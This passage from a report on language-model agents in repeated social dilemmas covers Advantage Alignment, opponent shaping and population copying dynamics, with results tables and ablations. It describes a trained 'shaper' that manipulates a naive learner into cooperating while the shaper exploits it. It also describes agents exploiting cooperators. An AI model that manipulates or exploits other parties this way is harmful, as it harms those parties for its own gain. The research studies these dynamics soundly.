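| Learner's advantage in the last round | Ordinary credit for defecting | Extra term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2 | +1 | −2.43 | −1.43 |
| −2 | +1 | +2.43 | +3.43 |

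Ordinary training would reinforce the defection in both cases. With the extra term, the learner becomes less likely to defect after a good round and even more likely to defect after a bad one, which is roughly how tit-for-tat behaves.

The derivation assumes that the more an action is worth to the opponent, the more likely the opponent is to choose it. If the learner helps the opponent after rounds that went well for the learner, helping the learner becomes worth more to the opponent, so the opponent should do it more often.

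The method uses the opponent's advantages during training, so it requires access to both players' rewards. Once trained, the agent acts only on what it can see in the game. If the strength β is too small, the agents become greedy as before, but if it is too large, they can increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably moved the agents away from greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

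They made two further changes. The agent played half of its training games against an older version of itself instead of the current one. They also compared returns only between games with the same random starting conditions, as in their ordinary training.

### How the trained agents fared

Piche and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way with eight random seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with constant cooperators. Against a constant defector they lost the first round and then mostly defected. In the splitting games the average payoffs were:

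| Opponent | Split No-Comm: agent, opponent | Trust-and-Split: agent, opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Against greedy players, the agents earned almost as much as a greedy player would and far more than a constant cooperator would. In Split No-Comm, a greedy player earned 86.5 against the agents and 141.7 against a constant cooperator.

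The agents were less fair to cooperators. In Split No-Comm they averaged 134 against cooperators, which counts as exploitation here because it exceeds R. In Trust-and-Split they earned more than their partners but less than the 49.9 that mutual cooperation yields. The agents have nothing to fear from a cooperator, and the added term does not require an equal split.

Piche and colleagues then froze these eight agents and trained a new naive learner against each. The learners could not exploit the frozen agents and learned to cooperate instead, as a selfish learner had done with Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent in Coins.

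The eight seeds in Split No-Comm averaged 109.8, about 86% of the maximum. Two of them stayed at the greedy payoff of 82.5, so the other six must have averaged about 119. Two seeds also failed in Trust-and-Split, where the other six must have averaged about 46. In the failed runs, the probabilities with which the model generated its words eventually diverged from those used in the training update, and the agents then produced badly formatted answers. The fault might be technical rather than strategic, but the mismatch appeared late, so it could also be a consequence of poor play.

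Advantage Alignment also failed when Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a model of similar size, in Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The method has therefore worked in these games with only one small language model, although nobody has yet tuned it for Olmo.

### Which parts of the remedy matter

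Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran each version with three seeds. The table gives average payoffs in self-play:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without older versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the grouping by starting conditions | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
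| Without the added term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the added term mattered in all three games. Without it, the agents became greedy in every run, even though they still played against older versions of themselves.

This shows that variety among opponents is not always enough to produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues got small recurrent networks to cooperate without any special term by mixing random memory-one players into their training. Older versions of an agent that is becoming greedy probably vary much less, and few of them would reward the agent for adapting. The two results are therefore compatible, but nobody has tried Weis and colleagues' mixture on language models in these games.

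Playing against older versions did help in Split No-Comm once the added term was in place. The grouping was decisive in Trust-and-Split, where payoffs depend heavily on the random hands, because without it an agent can easily mistake a lucky hand for a good request.

Piche and colleagues also tried to produce cooperation by giving each agent the sum of both agents' rewards. In Trust-and-Split this worked very well between copies, which earned 49.9. But the agents had no reason to learn to defend themselves, and they earned only 17.5 against greedy players, less than the 27.5 they would have earned by being greedy too.

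### Steering a learner in three payoff orders

Advantage Alignment trains both players to be reciprocal, whereas in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi gave only one player the means to influence the other. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and each move was a single word or letter. The players were trained with PPO and played games of 20 rounds.

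The naive learner observed the last round and updated after every game. The other player, the *shaper*, also observed how often each outcome had occurred over a series of five games. It updated only at the end of the series, to maximise its total payoff over the series. It could therefore learn how its behaviour in one game changed its opponent in the next, without access to the opponent's weights or learning rule.

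After training, each pair played 100 games with fixed weights. The results for the shaper are averages over five seeds:

| Game | T, R, P, S | Greed | Fear | Two naive learners earn | Shaper earns | Naive opponent earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 3, 2, −5, 1 | 1 | −6 | 2.00 on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
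| Stag hunt | 3, 4, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.30 on average | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, every naive pair ended in mutual defection, as the larger models of Piche and colleagues did. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cooperated much less, held that level for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely.

A competent learner would have gone back to defecting. This one did not, possibly because a policy-gradient learner learns about defection only from rounds in which it defects, and those rounds become rare once training has made cooperation almost certain. The measurement after training held both players fixed, so it does not show whether the learner would eventually have gone back to defecting with more training.

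In chicken, the shaper acted much like Bully and soon committed to driving straight. The learner's best reply was then to swerve for a payoff of 1, since a crash would give it −5. Two naive learners also ended with one player swerving and the other driving straight, so they averaged 2 because one got 3 and the other got 1 in each run. The shaper made sure that it got the 3, but it didn't make the outcome worse for the pair in this game.

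In the stag hunt, the shaper's influence helped both players. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hunting hare and earned 1 each, whereas every pair with a shaper hunted stag and earned nearly 4 each. Nobody can gain by exploiting a stag hunter, so it was in the shaper's own interest to get its opponent to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found that even GPT-5.2, a much newer model, regularly struggled to identify and play the better equilibrium in a stag hunt.

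Segura and colleagues also raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6, which removed its incentive to exploit a cooperator (greed). Pairs of naive learners still defected, because the other player's payoffs were unchanged. With a shaper, both players learned to cooperate, and the naive player earned 2.86. Shaping can therefore benefit or harm the opponent, depending on what the shaper gains from cooperation.

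### When a model's starting habits make a difference

How a language model behaves before training seems to matter more in chicken and the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, the players' starting behaviour can determine which of them gives way.

Segura and colleagues found a clear case of this while testing whether extra information alone would help a naive learner. They gave one player in chicken a record of the current game, and it got its preferred outcome in 80% of runs. When they changed only the letters its opponent used for the two moves, the player lost every time and earned 1 instead of 3. The model's associations with the new, arbitrary letters had made the opponent much more likely to drive straight at the start, and this initial bias decided which player gave way.

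In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners ended up defecting however cooperative they were at first. Against a shaper, learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time ended up earning 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 respectively, so those that started out more cooperative did slightly worse. These differences are too small to be sure of, but there is no sign that starting out cooperative protected the learners.

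### Populations of hundreds of agents

People who deploy language models may also copy what works for others, which can change a population even if no model learns anything. Willis, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. These models are recent, but they are smaller members of their families and ran with low reasoning effort.

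Each model wrote strategies in plain language, following an instruction to be either selfish or concerned for the group, and then turned them into code. The programs could then play thousands of games with little computation. They received only the number of players who had cooperated in each earlier round, not which players they were.

Each of the three games lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, contributions double in value and everyone shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the players contribute. In the common pool game, taking too much destroys a resource that would otherwise grow back.

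Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an instruction. After every four games, each user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen other user and was somewhat more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. A few users also switched at random. The table shows the results after about 2,000 such steps, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%):

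| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with a group-minded instruction, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The payoffs explain much of the difference in the public goods game. A player that contributes 1 gets back 2/n in a group of n players, so it loses 0.5 by contributing in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Greed is therefore higher in the larger group, although universal contribution is worth 1 more per player than no contribution at both sizes.

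Small groups also differ more from each other. Some groups of four consist entirely of group-minded programs, which earn a lot, so other users copy them. This almost never happens in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also varied how strongly users responded to payoffs. This changed the outcomes, but the risk was still greater in larger groups.

In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs cooperated enough to keep welfare fairly high even without any group-minded programs, while GPT's selfish programs brought welfare close to the minimum. In the common pool game, however, groups of 64 made up only of Gemini's group-minded programs reached just half of the possible welfare.

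Copying successful models can increase cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly. Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations that shifted towards the models with the highest payoffs. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from universal cooperation, average payoffs fell from 7% to 2% in one-shot games but rose from 59% to 99% in repeated games.

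The players in those repeated games met in pairs or groups of three and could see each other's recent moves, so they could withhold cooperation from a player that had defected. In Willis and colleagues' large groups, a program that stopped cooperating punished everyone at once. Advantage Alignment could have a similar problem. Its version for more than two agents, in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), multiplies every other agent's advantage by the same sum of the learner's past advantages. That sum reflects how well the learner has been doing, but not which of the other agents was responsible.
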